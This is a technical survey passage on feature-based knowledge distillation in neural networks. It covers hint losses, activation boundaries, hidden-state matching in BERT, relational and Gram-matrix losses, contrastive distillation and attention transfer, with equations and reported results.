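Romero and colleagues train the student in two stages. The first trains only the regressor and the student's layers up to the guided one, using only the hint loss. They then discard the regressor and train the whole student on correct labels and the teacher's soft targets, as in ordinary distillation. They chose middle layers because a guided layer near the end would leave the student too little freedom.

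On CIFAR-10, three of their four students beat the teacher.

| Network | Layers | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 5 | 9 million | 90.18% |
| Student 1 | 11 | 250,000 | 89.01% |
| Student 2 | 11 | 862,000 | 91.06% |
| Student 3 | 13 | 1.6 million | 91.10% |
| Student 4 | 19 | 2.5 million | 91.61% |

These figures combine the effects of hints, soft targets and extra depth. An experiment on MNIST separates them. One thin student had an error rate of 1.9% when trained on labels. Soft targets, which are the teacher's outputs, gave most of the improvement, reducing the error rate to 0.65%. Adding hints reduced it to 0.51%, compared with 0.55% for the teacher.

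Hints made the biggest difference to whether deep students could train at all. With a budget of 30 million multiplications per image, training on labels failed for networks of more than five layers. Soft targets raised the limit to seven, and hints made it possible to train a network of 13. Romero and colleagues point out that their method differs from ordinary distillation only in its starting point, because the student never sees the teacher's features again once the second stage begins. So the hints may have helped mainly by solving an optimisation problem. Residual connections and batch normalisation, both introduced in 2015, have since made that problem much less severe. But the second stage failed when they first trained the first half of the student to predict the class labels instead of the teacher's features.

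### Active neurons and their values

Researchers later asked which aspect of the features a student should match. Many networks use the ReLU function, $\max(0, x)$, which sets negative values to zero. A neuron is active on an input if its value before the ReLU is positive, and its activation boundary separates the inputs that activate it from those that don't. Heo, Lee and colleagues argued in *Knowledge Transfer via Distillation of Activation Boundaries Formed by Hidden Neurons* (2018) that these boundaries matter more than the exact values, because a ReLU network combines them to form its decisions.

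Squared error is badly suited to copying the boundaries. Suppose a neuron has a value of 0.1 in the teacher and −0.1 in the student. After the ReLU, these become 0.1 and 0, so the loss is only 0.01, although the neuron is active in one network and inactive in the other. If the values were 5 and 4, the loss would be 1, although both neurons are active. Heo and colleagues replaced squared error with a loss that depends only on whether the teacher's neuron, with value $t$, is active:

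$$\ell(t,s) = \begin{cases} \max(0,\ \mu - s)^2 & \text{if } t > 0 \\ \max(0,\ \mu + s)^2 & \text{if } t \le 0. \end{cases}$$

Here $s$ is the student's value and $\mu$ is a safety margin. With a margin of 1, the first pair of values now gives a loss of 1.21 and the second gives zero.

They tested this on a student with the same architecture as its teacher. With squared error, the two networks agreed on whether a neuron was active in 56% to 67% of cases, where chance would give 50%. The new loss raised agreement to between 93% and 96%, and the student's error rate fell from 10.1% to 5.1%. The advantage was largest when data were scarce. A smaller student trained on 500 images, or 1% of CIFAR-10, had an error rate of 48.3% with soft targets, 49.9% with FitNets-style hints and 21.5% with activation boundaries. With all 50,000 images, the three rates were 6.2%, 6.3% and 5.6%. Hinton and colleagues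 had found that soft targets worked well with 3% of a speech dataset, but that was still about 60 hours of audio.

Heo, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *A Comprehensive Overhaul of Feature Distillation*, combined boundaries with magnitudes. They objected to output distillation on the grounds that a good teacher's outputs hardly differ from the correct labels. Their method compares features just before the ReLU. The student must match the teacher's positive values exactly, but where the teacher's value is negative, the student's value only has to fall below a modest negative target. If that target is −0.5, a student value of −2 adds nothing to the loss and a value of 0.2 adds 0.49. Moving the comparison to before the ReLU produced 1.56 points of the 2.29-point improvement over a simpler feature loss.

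On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 student had an error rate of 23.72% without a teacher, 22.85% with soft targets and 21.65% with the overhauled feature loss, slightly below its much larger teacher's 21.69%. The method also improved object detectors.

They then measured how closely students' outputs matched the teacher's on CIFAR-100 test images.

| Training method | Error rate | KL divergence between student and teacher |
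|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 27.32% | 0.732 |
| Soft targets | 26.47% | 0.706 |
| FitNets | 26.30% | 0.799 |
| Activation boundaries | 26.02% | 0.756 |
| Feature overhaul | 24.08% | 0.572 |

The overhaul's loss doesn't include the teacher's outputs, yet students trained with it matched those outputs more closely than students trained on them directly. This complicates the functional view, because copying features might work better even for someone who cares only about copying the function. FitNets and activation boundaries, however, made students more accurate but less like their teacher. Both methods use features only at the start of training, so their students could move away from the teacher afterwards.

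These output baselines were weak by later standards. The ResNet-50 student trained for 100 passes over ImageNet and reached 78.35% accuracy. Two years later, Beyer and colleagues trained the same architecture to 82.31% using only the teacher's outputs, although they used a better teacher and 96 times as many passes.

### Hidden states in BERT

In 2019, researchers applied the same idea to BERT, a transformer that Google had released the year before for classifying and analysing text. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Patient Knowledge Distillation for BERT Model Compression*, had noticed that students trained on outputs soon stopped improving on test data, and suspected overfitting. They added a loss on the hidden features of a single token, the special one at the start of each input from which BERT makes its prediction:

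$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hidden}} = \sum_{j} \left\lVert \frac{h^S_j}{\lVert h^S_j \rVert} - \frac{h^T_{g(j)}}{\lVert h^T_{g(j)} \rVert} \right\rVert^2.$$

Dividing each vector by its length leaves only its direction. The function $g$ determines which teacher layer each student layer copies. For a six-layer student and a twelve-layer teacher, the "skip" scheme uses teacher layers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and the "last" scheme uses layers 7 to 11.

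On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the six-layer student scored 80.4% with labels only, 80.2% with soft targets and 81.5% with the skip scheme. Its accuracy improved by less than a point on most of the other tasks and fell slightly on the paraphrase dataset MRPC.

Jiao, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *TinyBERT*, matched the features of every token, along with the word embeddings, the attention matrices and finally the outputs. Their four-layer student had 14.5 million parameters, compared with 109 million for BERT, and averaged 77.0 on GLUE, a collection of language tasks. The teacher averaged 79.5, and an undistilled model of the student's size averaged 70.2. It is hard to say how much of this gain came from the hidden features, because the student also learned from attention and from a training set expanded with altered copies of each sentence. But the general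 pretraining stage used no output loss. In preliminary experiments, adding one brought no improvement once the student matched the internal signals.

### What the projector does

TinyBERT's layers are 312 numbers wide and BERT's are 768. As a projector, Jiao and colleagues use a learned matrix $W$, which multiplies the student's features $H^S$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hid}} = \text{MSE}(H^S W,\ H^T).$$

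The linear projection matrix is trained together with the student and is not needed afterwards. Because of it, each student neuron doesn't have to copy a particular teacher neuron. The student can arrange its features differently, as long as weighted sums of them reproduce the teacher's features.

Heo and colleagues explain why the projector, which they call a connector, should be simple. If a student's features need only a simple conversion to become the teacher's, the student must already have the same level of knowledge. This does not follow if the projector is powerful, because the projector could do the teacher's remaining computation itself and leave the student with little to learn.

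The regressor's size becomes a practical problem in image networks. Suppose a student layer has 32 channels on a 16 by 16 grid and the teacher's has 192 channels on an 8 by 8 grid. A regressor that connects every student value to every teacher value would need about 100 million weights, 40 times as many as the largest CIFAR-10 student in *FitNets* has. Romero and colleagues used a convolutional regressor, which applies the same weights at every position and would need about 500,000 here.

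A linear projector also has a limit that training cannot remove. If the student's layer has 312 dimensions, its projected features can vary in at most 312 directions in the teacher's 768-dimensional space. Squared error is lowest when these are the directions in which the teacher's features vary most, whether or not they matter for the task. Brown and Russell (2026), in *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, similarly criticize feature matching in general for treating everything in the hidden state as equally valuable.

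### Answers that the output gets wrong

Brown and Russell also provide some of the best recent evidence that features contain more information than outputs. Their teacher was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they kept fixed. They collected the last token's hidden features at all 28 layers for each multiple-choice question, then trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict the correct answer from those features.

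On AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra word problems, the teacher answered 44.7% of questions correctly and the probe 50.3%. So on at least one question in twenty, the probe found the right answer where the teacher's output was wrong. On MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, the teacher scored 71.4% and the probe 73.5%. Brown and Russell explain that the teacher's output layer learned to predict the next token of ordinary text, and so may be poorly suited to choosing between the letters A to E.

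They then used the probe's probabilities as soft targets for a student of 86 million parameters.

| Student's training signal | AQuA-RAT | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels only | 29.3% | 52.3% | 73.5% | 31.8% |
| Teacher's output probabilities | 26.6% | 50.9% | 74.4% | 24.5% |
| Teacher's hidden features | 27.4% | 38.6% | 69.7% | 29.6% |
| Probe's probabilities | 29.4% | 50.1% | 75.1% | 30.7% |

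The probe was a better teacher than the model's own output on three of the four tests. Labels alone did better on ARC-Challenge and MMLU, so Brown and Russell overstate their case when they write that the method consistently matches or exceeds supervised learning. All these students are also weak. Guessing would score 20% on AQuA-RAT and 25% on MMLU.

The probe also had an advantage, because it learned from the correct answers. A cleaner test is a variant trained without labels, using only the fact that exactly one option must be right. The student trained from it still beat output distillation on AQuA-RAT (28.5%) and MMLU (26.8%), but did slightly worse than output distillation on the two ARC tests.

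Feature matching did badly in this experiment, especially on ARC-Challenge. The successful student was given only the probabilities that the probe had calculated from the teacher's hidden features, not the features themselves. These results therefore support the claim that the features contain information missing from the output, but not the claim that a student should copy them.

### Decoding each layer into words

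DistillLens turns hidden features into probabilities without a trained probe. It uses the logit lens, a technique from interpretability research that applies the model's own output matrix $W_U$ to an intermediate layer:

$$p^{(l)} = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, h^{(l)}\big).$$

The result is roughly what the model would predict if it stopped at layer $l$. After "The ferry was late because it had lost an", a middle layer might still spread its probability over many nouns, while a later one concentrates it on "engine". The student learns to match these distributions at several depths, as well as the final output. Dhakal and colleagues prefer this to squared error because two errors of equal size in feature space can have very different effects on the predicted words. They compare the distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average KL divergence of the two distributions from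 their midpoint. It penalises the student for both overestimating and underestimating the teacher's probabilities.

The main DistillLens experiment distilled a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters into one with 120 million. The student's answers to five sets of instructions were scored by Rouge-L, which measures overlap with reference answers. Standard distillation averaged 17.20, and reversing the KL divergence gave 17.56. Adding squared-error matching of hidden features raised the score to 20.38, and DistillLens reached 21.12, compared with 23.52 for the teacher. Most of the gain came from using intermediate layers at all, and the logit lens added less than a point. The lens made more difference for a student with 340 million parameters, which scored 23.72 with DistillLens and 21.26 with squared-error matching.

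About three quarters of the smaller student's improvement over standard distillation came from two of the five instruction sets, which have only Rouge-L scores. On the other three, where GPT-4o mini also graded the answers, its scores rose by about one point on average. GPT-2 was already old at the time of the experiment, but DistillLens also raised the average score of a 1.1-billion-parameter Llama student from 23.82 to 25.48.

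### Training on features alone

In most feature methods, the student also learns from labels or soft targets, so it is hard to tell what the features contribute. In *Logit-Based Losses Limit the Effectiveness of Feature Knowledge Distillation*, Cooper, Chen and colleagues (2025) separated the two by training the student's backbone (all the layers up to the last one that copies the teacher) on feature losses only. They trained the classifier on top with labels, but stopped the gradient from the labels before it reached the backbone.

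With the usual choice of teacher layers, one from the end of each stage of the network, training failed to converge in 6 of 12 cases. Cooper and colleagues therefore scored every teacher layer for quality:

$$Q = S + \sqrt{I \cdot E}.$$

Separation, $S$, is high when examples of the same class have similar features and examples of different classes don't. Information, $I$, measures the variety within each class, which the labels don't record. Efficiency, $E$, is low when the features are larger than they need to be. The score includes it because large features made training unstable. Early layers tend to add variety and late layers tend to compress each class towards a single point, so in convolutional networks the score peaks between the two. For a ResNet-34 teacher, the standard rule selects layers 3, 7, 13 and 16, while the score selects layers 12 to 15.

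Across three image datasets and four pairs of networks, the method beat seven alternatives by up to 15% in accuracy. The alternatives remained less accurate even with almost five times as much training. Gains were larger on harder datasets and smaller for vision transformers, whose last layers score well and whose outputs are therefore better teaching signals. Cooper and colleagues conclude that output losses prevent a student from learning everything it could from the features, but also protect it from badly chosen layers. The largest dataset had 110,000 small images, and the experiments do not show that the result holds at the scale of ImageNet.

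### Matching the layers in reverse

If features transfer the steps of the teacher's computation, the order of the steps should matter. Yu, Wen and Mou (2025) tested this in *Revisiting Intermediate-Layer Matching in Knowledge Distillation* by training three-layer students to copy layers of a twelve-layer BERT. Some students copied the layers in reverse order, so their first layer copied a late layer of the teacher and their last layer copied an early one. Others copied the layers in random order, or copied the teacher's middle layer in all three of their own. All the students also learned from the teacher's outputs. The table gives the students' accuracy on MNLI, where the teacher scored 84.5%.

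| Student's initial weights | No matching | Forward | Reverse | Random order | Middle layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.2% | 72.5% | 69.3% | 71.2% | 74.0% |
| Copied from the teacher | 77.4% | 79.7% | 79.2% | 79.3% | 79.4% |

Reverse matching kept about two thirds of the benefit when the student's initial weights were random and almost four fifths when they came from the teacher. On English–Romanian translation, forward matching raised the BLEU score of randomly initialised students from 8.02 to 18.13, and reverse matching raised it to 17.15. The one exception was DART, a data-to-text task, where every kind of matching made randomly initialised students worse, perhaps because they overfitted.

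Yu and colleagues explain the result geometrically. Let $s$ be the student's features for some input, $a$ the features of the "right" teacher layer and $b$ those of the "wrong" one. A small step of size $\varepsilon$ from $s$ towards $b$ changes the squared distance to $a$ by

$$-2\varepsilon\,(a-s)\cdot(b-s) + \varepsilon^2\,\lVert b-s\rVert^2.$$

For small steps the first term dominates, and it is negative whenever the angle at $s$ between the directions to $a$ and $b$ is acute. In that case, training on the wrong layer also brings the student closer to the right one. Yu and colleagues measured these angles on MNLI and on the translation task, and most were acute.

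Acute angles are unsurprising in a transformer. Each layer adds its result to a running total instead of replacing it, so different layers share much of their content. If the student starts far from all of the teacher's layers, they also lie in similar directions from it, just as two houses in the same distant town lie on nearly the same bearing. The explanation is incomplete, because Yu and colleagues measured the angles but didn't vary them to see whether the benefit changed.

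The student does nearly as well when it copies the teacher's layers in reverse order, and the randomly initialised student did better copying one middle layer three times than copying the layers in the correct order. These results count against the idea that a student learns the teacher's derivation step by step. It more likely learns something that many of the teacher's layers share. Similarly, in DistillLens, a single middle layer provided 3.06 points of the 3.56-point gain over the reverse-KL baseline, and matching the first five layers worked almost as well as matching the last five.

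Cooper and colleagues found that layer choice is critical, which seems to contradict this, but they trained their students' backbones without an output loss. When they restored it, the choice of layers mattered much less. Yu and colleagues kept the output loss throughout. When the outputs define the task, features from almost any layer may be enough to move a student into a good region from which to learn it. That would also explain why matching added only about two points on MNLI once the student had inherited some of the teacher's weights. All the matching strategies in the reverse-layer experiment used a trained teacher, so we don't know how much of the benefit depends on what the teacher had learned. Copying the features of an untrained network would be a useful control.

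## The view that knowledge lies in the relations between examples

Advocates of relational distillation suggest that if students learn something that many of their teacher's layers share, it may be which inputs a network represents as similar. One network may represent a photograph of a cat as (1, 0) and another as (0, 1). On this view, the specific numbers don't matter as long as both networks place the photograph close to those of other cats, further from dogs and further still from aeroplanes.

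Park, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Relational Knowledge Distillation*, take this idea from the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, who held that a sign has meaning only through its differences from other signs in the same language. They argue that an image gets its meaning from its relations to other images, so a student network should copy those relations rather than each image's features. A mathematical argument about rotation also supports this view.

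### The argument from rotation

Write a layer's features for one input as a row vector $h$, and let $W$ be the weights of the next layer, which computes $hW$. Let $R$ be a rotation or reflection, so that $RR^\top = I$. If we rotate the features and counter-rotate the weights, the next layer computes

$$(hR)(R^\top W) = h\,(RR^\top)\,W = hW.$$

Everything later in the network receives the same numbers as before, so the outputs are identical for every input.

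Suppose two images have the features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the next layer is a single neuron with weights 3 and 5. It outputs 3 for the first image and 5 for the second. Rotating by 90 degrees turns the features into (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the matching change to the weights makes them −5 and 3, so the outputs stay the same. But the squared error between the old and new features is 2 for each image, so coordinate matching would penalise a student with the rotated features even though its outputs match the teacher's. The Gram matrix is the same before and after, because each image still has an inner product of 1 with itself and 0 with the other.

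Han proves this for any number of examples. Let $H_T$ and $H_S$ contain the teacher's and student's features, with one row per example and the same width. Then

$$\lVert H_T - H_S R\rVert_F^2 = \lVert H_T\rVert_F^2 + \lVert H_S\rVert_F^2 - 2\,\text{tr}\big(R^\top H_S^\top H_T\big).$$

Only the last term depends on $R$. Unless $H_S^\top H_T$ is zero, that term changes with the rotation, and students that compute the same function get different losses. In the example above, the loss can be anything from 0 to 8. The Gram matrix doesn't change, because

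$$(HR)(HR)^\top = HRR^\top H^\top = HH^\top.$$

Conversely, two sets of features with the same width and the same Gram matrix differ only by a rotation or reflection. The Gram matrix therefore preserves everything about these examples' features except the choice of axes.

Han also measured the effect of rotating the 896-dimensional features from layer 12 of Qwen2.5-0.5B. As the rotation increased from none to fully random, the squared error rose from 0 to about 700,000 per example, while the losses based on CKA and the normalised Gram matrix stayed at zero. This follows from the algebra, so the measurement mainly shows how large the squared error becomes. In 896 dimensions, a random rotation leaves a typical vector almost perpendicular to its original direction, which makes the squared error about twice the features' squared length.

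### Where the argument is exact

A transformer normalises the residual stream, the running total of its layers' outputs, before applying weights to it. A common method, RMSNorm, rescales each vector to a standard length. Rotation doesn't interfere with this because it leaves lengths unchanged. But RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale, and a rotation mixes the coordinates. Han therefore treats the argument as only approximate for general rotations of real transformers, with an error that depends on how much the scales vary.

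This concession is larger than it needs to be. In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) first multiply the learned scales into the weights of the following layer. They prove that any rotation then leaves the model's function exactly unchanged, provided it is also applied to the embeddings, the output head and every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream. Their compression method relies on this invariance to rotate the features so that the least important directions line up with particular coordinates, then deletes those coordinates. Llama-2 70B lost up to 25% of its parameters this way and kept 99% of its performance on tasks it had not trained for. *QuaRot* (2024) uses the same invariance to run language models with 4-bit numbers.

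Some transformers use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, so the model must be rewritten in RMSNorm form before arbitrary rotations become harmless. With either normalization, all layers share the residual stream and must rotate together. A student that copies several layers therefore has to account for only one arbitrary frame, shared by all of them.

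The argument is weaker for layers that end in a ReLU. Such a layer can't output −1, so no student could produce the rotated feature (−1, 0) there. The layer can reorder its neurons or multiply each by a positive number, but it can't rotate its features freely. Han calls the argument exact for a simple ReLU network, but rotating the features requires an extra matrix after the ReLU. The result is no longer a network of the same kind, even though the next layer can undo the rotation. There is therefore some reason to treat individual neurons in these layers as meaningful, as the work on activation boundaries assumed.

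The argument also does not prove that coordinate matching fails. A student that reproduces its teacher's exact coordinates has good features, and the only problem with the loss is that it penalises equally good alternatives. A learned projector, which *FitNets* and *TinyBERT* both used, solves this problem because it can undo any rotation of the student's features. The "patient" distillation of BERT compared hidden states without a projector. It divided each vector by its length, which removes differences of scale but not of rotation.

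### Matching distances and angles

Park and colleagues use two relational losses. Let $t_i$ and $s_i$ be the teacher's and student's features for image $i$. For every pair of images in a batch, the first loss compares their relative distance in the two networks:

$$\psi_D(t_i,t_j) = \frac{1}{\mu}\lVert t_i - t_j\rVert, \qquad \mathcal{L}_D = \sum_{i \neq j} \ell\big(\psi_D(t_i,t_j),\ \psi_D(s_i,s_j)\big).$$

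Here $\mu$ is the average distance between pairs in that network's features, and $\ell$ is the Huber loss, which is half the squared difference for small differences and grows linearly for large ones. Suppose the teacher places three images at distances of 3, 4 and 5 from one another. The average is 4, so the relative distances are 0.75, 1 and 1.25. A student that places them at distances of 6, 8 and 10 has the same relative distances, so its loss is zero, whatever the width of its layer.

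The second loss takes three images at a time and compares the cosine of the angle at the middle one:

$$\psi_A(t_i,t_j,t_k) = \frac{(t_i-t_j)\cdot(t_k-t_j)}{\lVert t_i-t_j\rVert\,\lVert t_k-t_j\rVert}.$$

Park and colleagues found that the angle-based loss often led to faster convergence and better students, but it requires more computation because a batch of 128 images has about a million angles, compared with 8,128 pairs.

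The method did best at image retrieval, where a network's only task is to place images of the same category close together. The usual score is the share of images whose nearest neighbour belongs to the same category. On a dataset of 196 car models, a ResNet-50 teacher scored 77.2%. A smaller ResNet-18 student scored 68.8% when trained on labels, 73.1% with FitNets-style hints, and 82.5% with the two relational losses, which used no labels. Part of the student's lead over its teacher came from a difference in constraints, since the teacher's feature vectors had to have length 1 and the student's did not. With the same constraint, the student scored 80.0%.

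This improvement didn't carry over to other kinds of image. On birds, dogs and everyday objects, the student trained on cars did much worse than its teacher, which retrieved those images about as well as it had before training on cars. Park and colleagues conclude that relational training adapts a student strongly to its training domain at the expense of others.

Classification gave a different ranking. On CIFAR-100, a student scored 71.3% without a teacher, 73.0% with the relational losses, 74.3% with soft targets and 74.7% with both. This makes sense because retrieval uses the distances directly, while a classifier also needs weights that turn features into class scores, and the relational losses don't train those weights. Park and colleagues warn against using these losses alone where individual output values matter.

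### Matching the Gram matrix

Tung and Mori (2019), in *Similarity-Preserving Knowledge Distillation*, match similarities instead of distances. For a batch of $b$ images, they flatten each image's activations into one row, which gives a matrix $A$, and compute the Gram matrix $AA^\top$. Then they divide each row of that matrix by its length. If $G_T$ and $G_S$ are the results for teacher and student, the loss is

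$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SP}} = \frac{1}{b^2}\,\lVert G_T - G_S\rVert_F^2.$$

Both matrices are $b$ by $b$ regardless of layer width, so the method needs no projector. Networks of different widths can compute exactly the same function. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) extends the rotation argument to maps into a larger space, which turn a transformer into an equivalent wider one.

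Tung and Mori tested five pairs of networks on CIFAR-10. In all five, students trained with similarities made fewer errors than students trained with soft targets. In one pair, the student's error rate was 8.74% without a teacher, 7.94% with soft targets and 7.52% with similarities.

The teacher's similarities seem to contain more than the class labels, including finer distinctions such as which cats resemble one another. When Tung and Mori sorted a batch by class and displayed its similarity matrix, most of the bright entries formed square blocks, one for each class. But results were worse when they replaced the similarities between the teacher's activations with similarities from an oracle or from the teacher's output probabilities. Adding similarities from earlier layers brought no improvement, so the useful information was concentrated near the end of the network.

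CKA offers another way to compare Gram matrices, and turning it into a loss is simple:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CKA}} = 1 - \text{CKA}(H_S, H_T).$$

Han also uses a second loss, the squared difference between centred Gram matrices $\widehat K_S$ and $\widehat K_T$, each divided by its overall size. The division matters because doubling every feature would otherwise quadruple the Gram matrix. Multiplying out the square gives

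$$\left\lVert \frac{\widehat K_S}{\lVert \widehat K_S\rVert_F} - \frac{\widehat K_T}{\lVert \widehat K_T\rVert_F}\right\rVert_F^2 = 2 - 2\,\text{CKA}(H_S,H_T),$$

so the two losses are the same except for a factor of 2. Han cites their agreement in the Qwen measurement as evidence that the result isn't peculiar to CKA, but they could not have disagreed. The general proof supports that conclusion without the measurement.

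### Contrastive distillation

Tian, Krishnan and Isola (2019), in *Contrastive Representation Distillation*, object that matching output probabilities ignores structural knowledge in the teacher. Their method presents pairs of feature vectors, $t$ from the teacher and $s$ from the student. In a matched pair both vectors come from the same image, and for every matched pair there are $N$ mismatched ones, in which the images differ. A function $c(t,s)$, the critic, estimates the probability that a pair is matched. Student and critic train together to minimise

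$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{match}}\big[\log c(t,s)\big] - N\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatch}}\big[\log(1-c(t,s))\big].$$

The student lowers this loss by making its features for each image easy to match with the teacher's features for the same image and hard to confuse with those for other images.

The theoretical justification is that this maximises a lower bound on the mutual information $I(T;S)$, which measures how much one network's features reveal about the other's. By Bayes' rule, the best possible critic is

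$$c^*(t,s) = \frac{p(t,s)}{p(t,s) + N\,p(t)\,p(s)}.$$

Dropping the first term of the denominator can only make the fraction larger, so

$$\log c^*(t,s) \le \log\frac{p(t,s)}{p(t)\,p(s)} - \log N.$$

Averaged over matched pairs, the first term on the right is the mutual information. Rearranging gives

$$I(T;S) \ \ge\ \log N + \mathbb{E}_{\text{match}}\big[\log c^*(t,s)\big] \ \ge\ \log N - \mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}.$$

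The last step holds because no critic has a lower loss than $c^*$, and the mismatched pairs can only add to that loss. A lower contrastive loss therefore guarantees more shared information.

The guarantee is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, the loss is never negative, so the bound can't exceed $\log N$, which is 14 bits for 16,384 mismatched pairs. Second, almost any network, even an untrained one, gives every training image slightly different features. Those features already identify the image, so they share as much information with the teacher's features as the training set allows. If contrastive training helps, it is more likely because the critic is simple. The critic typically compares two vectors by their inner product, so the student has to represent the shared information in a form that this comparison can detect.

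Contrastive training also treats every other image as equally wrong. Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2024), in *Relational Representation Distillation*, point out that this pushes apart images of the same class. Their alternative compares each image with a bank of stored teacher features $m_j$ and turns the similarities into probabilities:

$$p^T_j \propto \exp(t\cdot m_j/\tau_T), \qquad p^S_j \propto \exp(s\cdot m_j/\tau_S).$$

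The student minimises the cross-entropy between the two distributions. Suppose the bank contains the teacher's features for the cat photograph, another cat, a dog and an aeroplane, and their similarities to the photograph are 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0. With a teacher temperature of 0.1, the target probabilities are about 0.876, 0.118, 0.006 and almost zero, so the second cat gets much more weight than the aeroplane. As the temperature approaches zero, the target becomes 1 for the photograph and 0 for everything else, and the loss becomes a standard contrastive loss.

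It is debatable whether contrastive distillation is relational, because it trains the student to match the teacher image by image and uses other images only for contrast. *Discriminative and Consistent Representation Distillation* (2024) observes that this leaves the similarities between different images unconstrained, and adds a term to control them. *Complementary Relation Contrastive Distillation* (2021) instead applies the mutual-information bound to relations between examples. *CLIP-RD* (2026), which distils models that embed images and text, still uses the bound.

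### What relational losses leave out

A relational loss constrains the geometry of the features but not the layer that uses them. In the two-image example, suppose a student has the rotated features (0, 1) and (−1, 0) but keeps the original weights, 3 and 5. Its Gram matrix still matches the teacher's exactly, yet it outputs 5 and −3 instead of 3 and 5. Han's restored language model, which predicted text badly despite its high CKA, had this kind of mismatch on a larger scale. The layer that uses the features therefore needs another training signal, usually the labels or the teacher's outputs.

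Relational losses also penalise some harmless differences. Stretching the first coordinate in the example by a factor of 3 and dividing the weight applied to it by 3 leaves the outputs unchanged, but raises the first diagonal entry of the Gram matrix from 1 to 9. Han acknowledges that any invertible linear map can be harmless if the next layer undoes it, and that Gram-based losses ignore only rotations, reflections and, after normalisation, uniform scaling. The objection to coordinate matching therefore also applies to relational matching, though in fewer cases. This objection matters less in the residual stream of a transformer, because stretching changes the vectors' relative lengths, and the normalisation step prevents the next layer from simply undoing that change.

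### Three treatments of the coordinate frame

Han sorts distillation objectives by how they deal with the arbitrary frame.

| Family | Treatment of the frame | What the student matches | Restores capability, according to Han |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | Discards it | Gram matrix or CKA | No, only geometry |
| Align-then-match | Fixes it first | Features after rotation or projection | Only if the aligned features suit the reading layer |
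| Output matching | Never uses it | Output probabilities | Yes |

For the second family, when the two layers have the same width, the rotation that brings the student closest to the teacher is $R^* = UV^\top$, where $H_S^\top H_T = U\Sigma V^\top$ is a singular value decomposition. This rotation maximises the trace in the earlier expansion. When the widths differ, a learned linear projector replaces the rotation.

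Han's last column depends partly on defining "capability" as any number computed from the output function, such as perplexity. Given that definition, it follows almost automatically that only output matching targets capability directly. The definition doesn't settle which signal helps a student of limited size learn the output function from limited data.

Han calls the three families exhaustive, on the grounds that a loss can only discard the frame, fix it or never read it. As a statement about frames, that may be true. But the third option covers more than outputs. DistillLens, for example, applies the output matrix $W_U$ to intermediate features. If the residual stream rotates, $W_U$ counter-rotates with everything else that reads the stream, and

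$$(hR)(R^\top W_U) = hW_U,$$

so the intermediate predictions stay the same. They come from inside the network and don't depend on the frame, yet they are neither Gram matrices nor aligned features nor the model's actual outputs.

Attention is another exception. A transformer scores how relevant token $j$ is to token $i$ by multiplying their features by two weight matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, and taking the inner product of the results. After a rotation, the score is

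$$\big(h_i R\,R^\top W_Q\big)\big(h_j R\,R^\top W_K\big)^\top = \big(h_i W_Q\big)\big(h_j W_K\big)^\top.$$

*Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) proves that these scores also stay the same when a further rotation is applied to both products. An internal signal can therefore be independent of the arbitrary frame and still depend on the weights applied to the features. The Gram matrix does not include those weights.

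## The view that knowledge lies in attention and sensitivity to the input

Some researchers hold that much of a trained network's skill lies in picking out the parts of an input that matter and responding to them. Similarly, a beginner who wants to identify birds may learn more from an expert's advice on where to look than from a list of correct names. On this view, the student network should learn to pick out the same parts as its teacher and then work out its own features and answers, though it may also pick up the teacher's shortcuts.

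"Attention" has two meanings in this research. For convolutional networks, an attention map is a summary that researchers compute from a layer's activations, and the network never uses it. In a transformer, attention weights are part of the computation, so changing them changes the output.

### Summing the channels

A convolutional layer produces a stack of grids, called channels. Each channel records how strongly one learned filter responds at each location in the picture. Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Paying More Attention to Attention*, collapse the $C$ channels $A_1, \dots, A_C$ into a single map by adding up powers of their absolute values:

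$$Q = \sum_{i=1}^{C} |A_i|^p.$$

Suppose a teacher's layer has two channels and four locations:

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} -2 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With $p = 2$, the map is

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 4+4 & 4+0 \\ 0+1 & 0+0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 4 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its length is $\sqrt{64+16+1} = 9$, and dividing by that gives 0.89, 0.44, 0.11 and 0. The student minimises the distance between its own normalised map and the teacher's, summed over several layers $j$, along with the ordinary loss on the labels:

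$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AT}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_j \left\lVert \frac{Q_S^j}{\lVert Q_S^j\rVert} - \frac{Q_T^j}{\lVert Q_T^j\rVert}\right\rVert.$$

A student whose map has the 8 and the 4 the wrong way round is at a distance of 0.63 from the teacher.

The map discards both the sign of each activation and the channel it came from. A student with a single channel containing 2.83, 2, 1 and 0 would have the same map, so the method needs no projector. With $p = 2$, each entry is the squared length of the feature vector at that location, so rotating the channels doesn't change the map either. Higher powers give more weight to the strongest responses, but the student's error rate varied by less than 0.2 points across powers of 1, 2 and 4.

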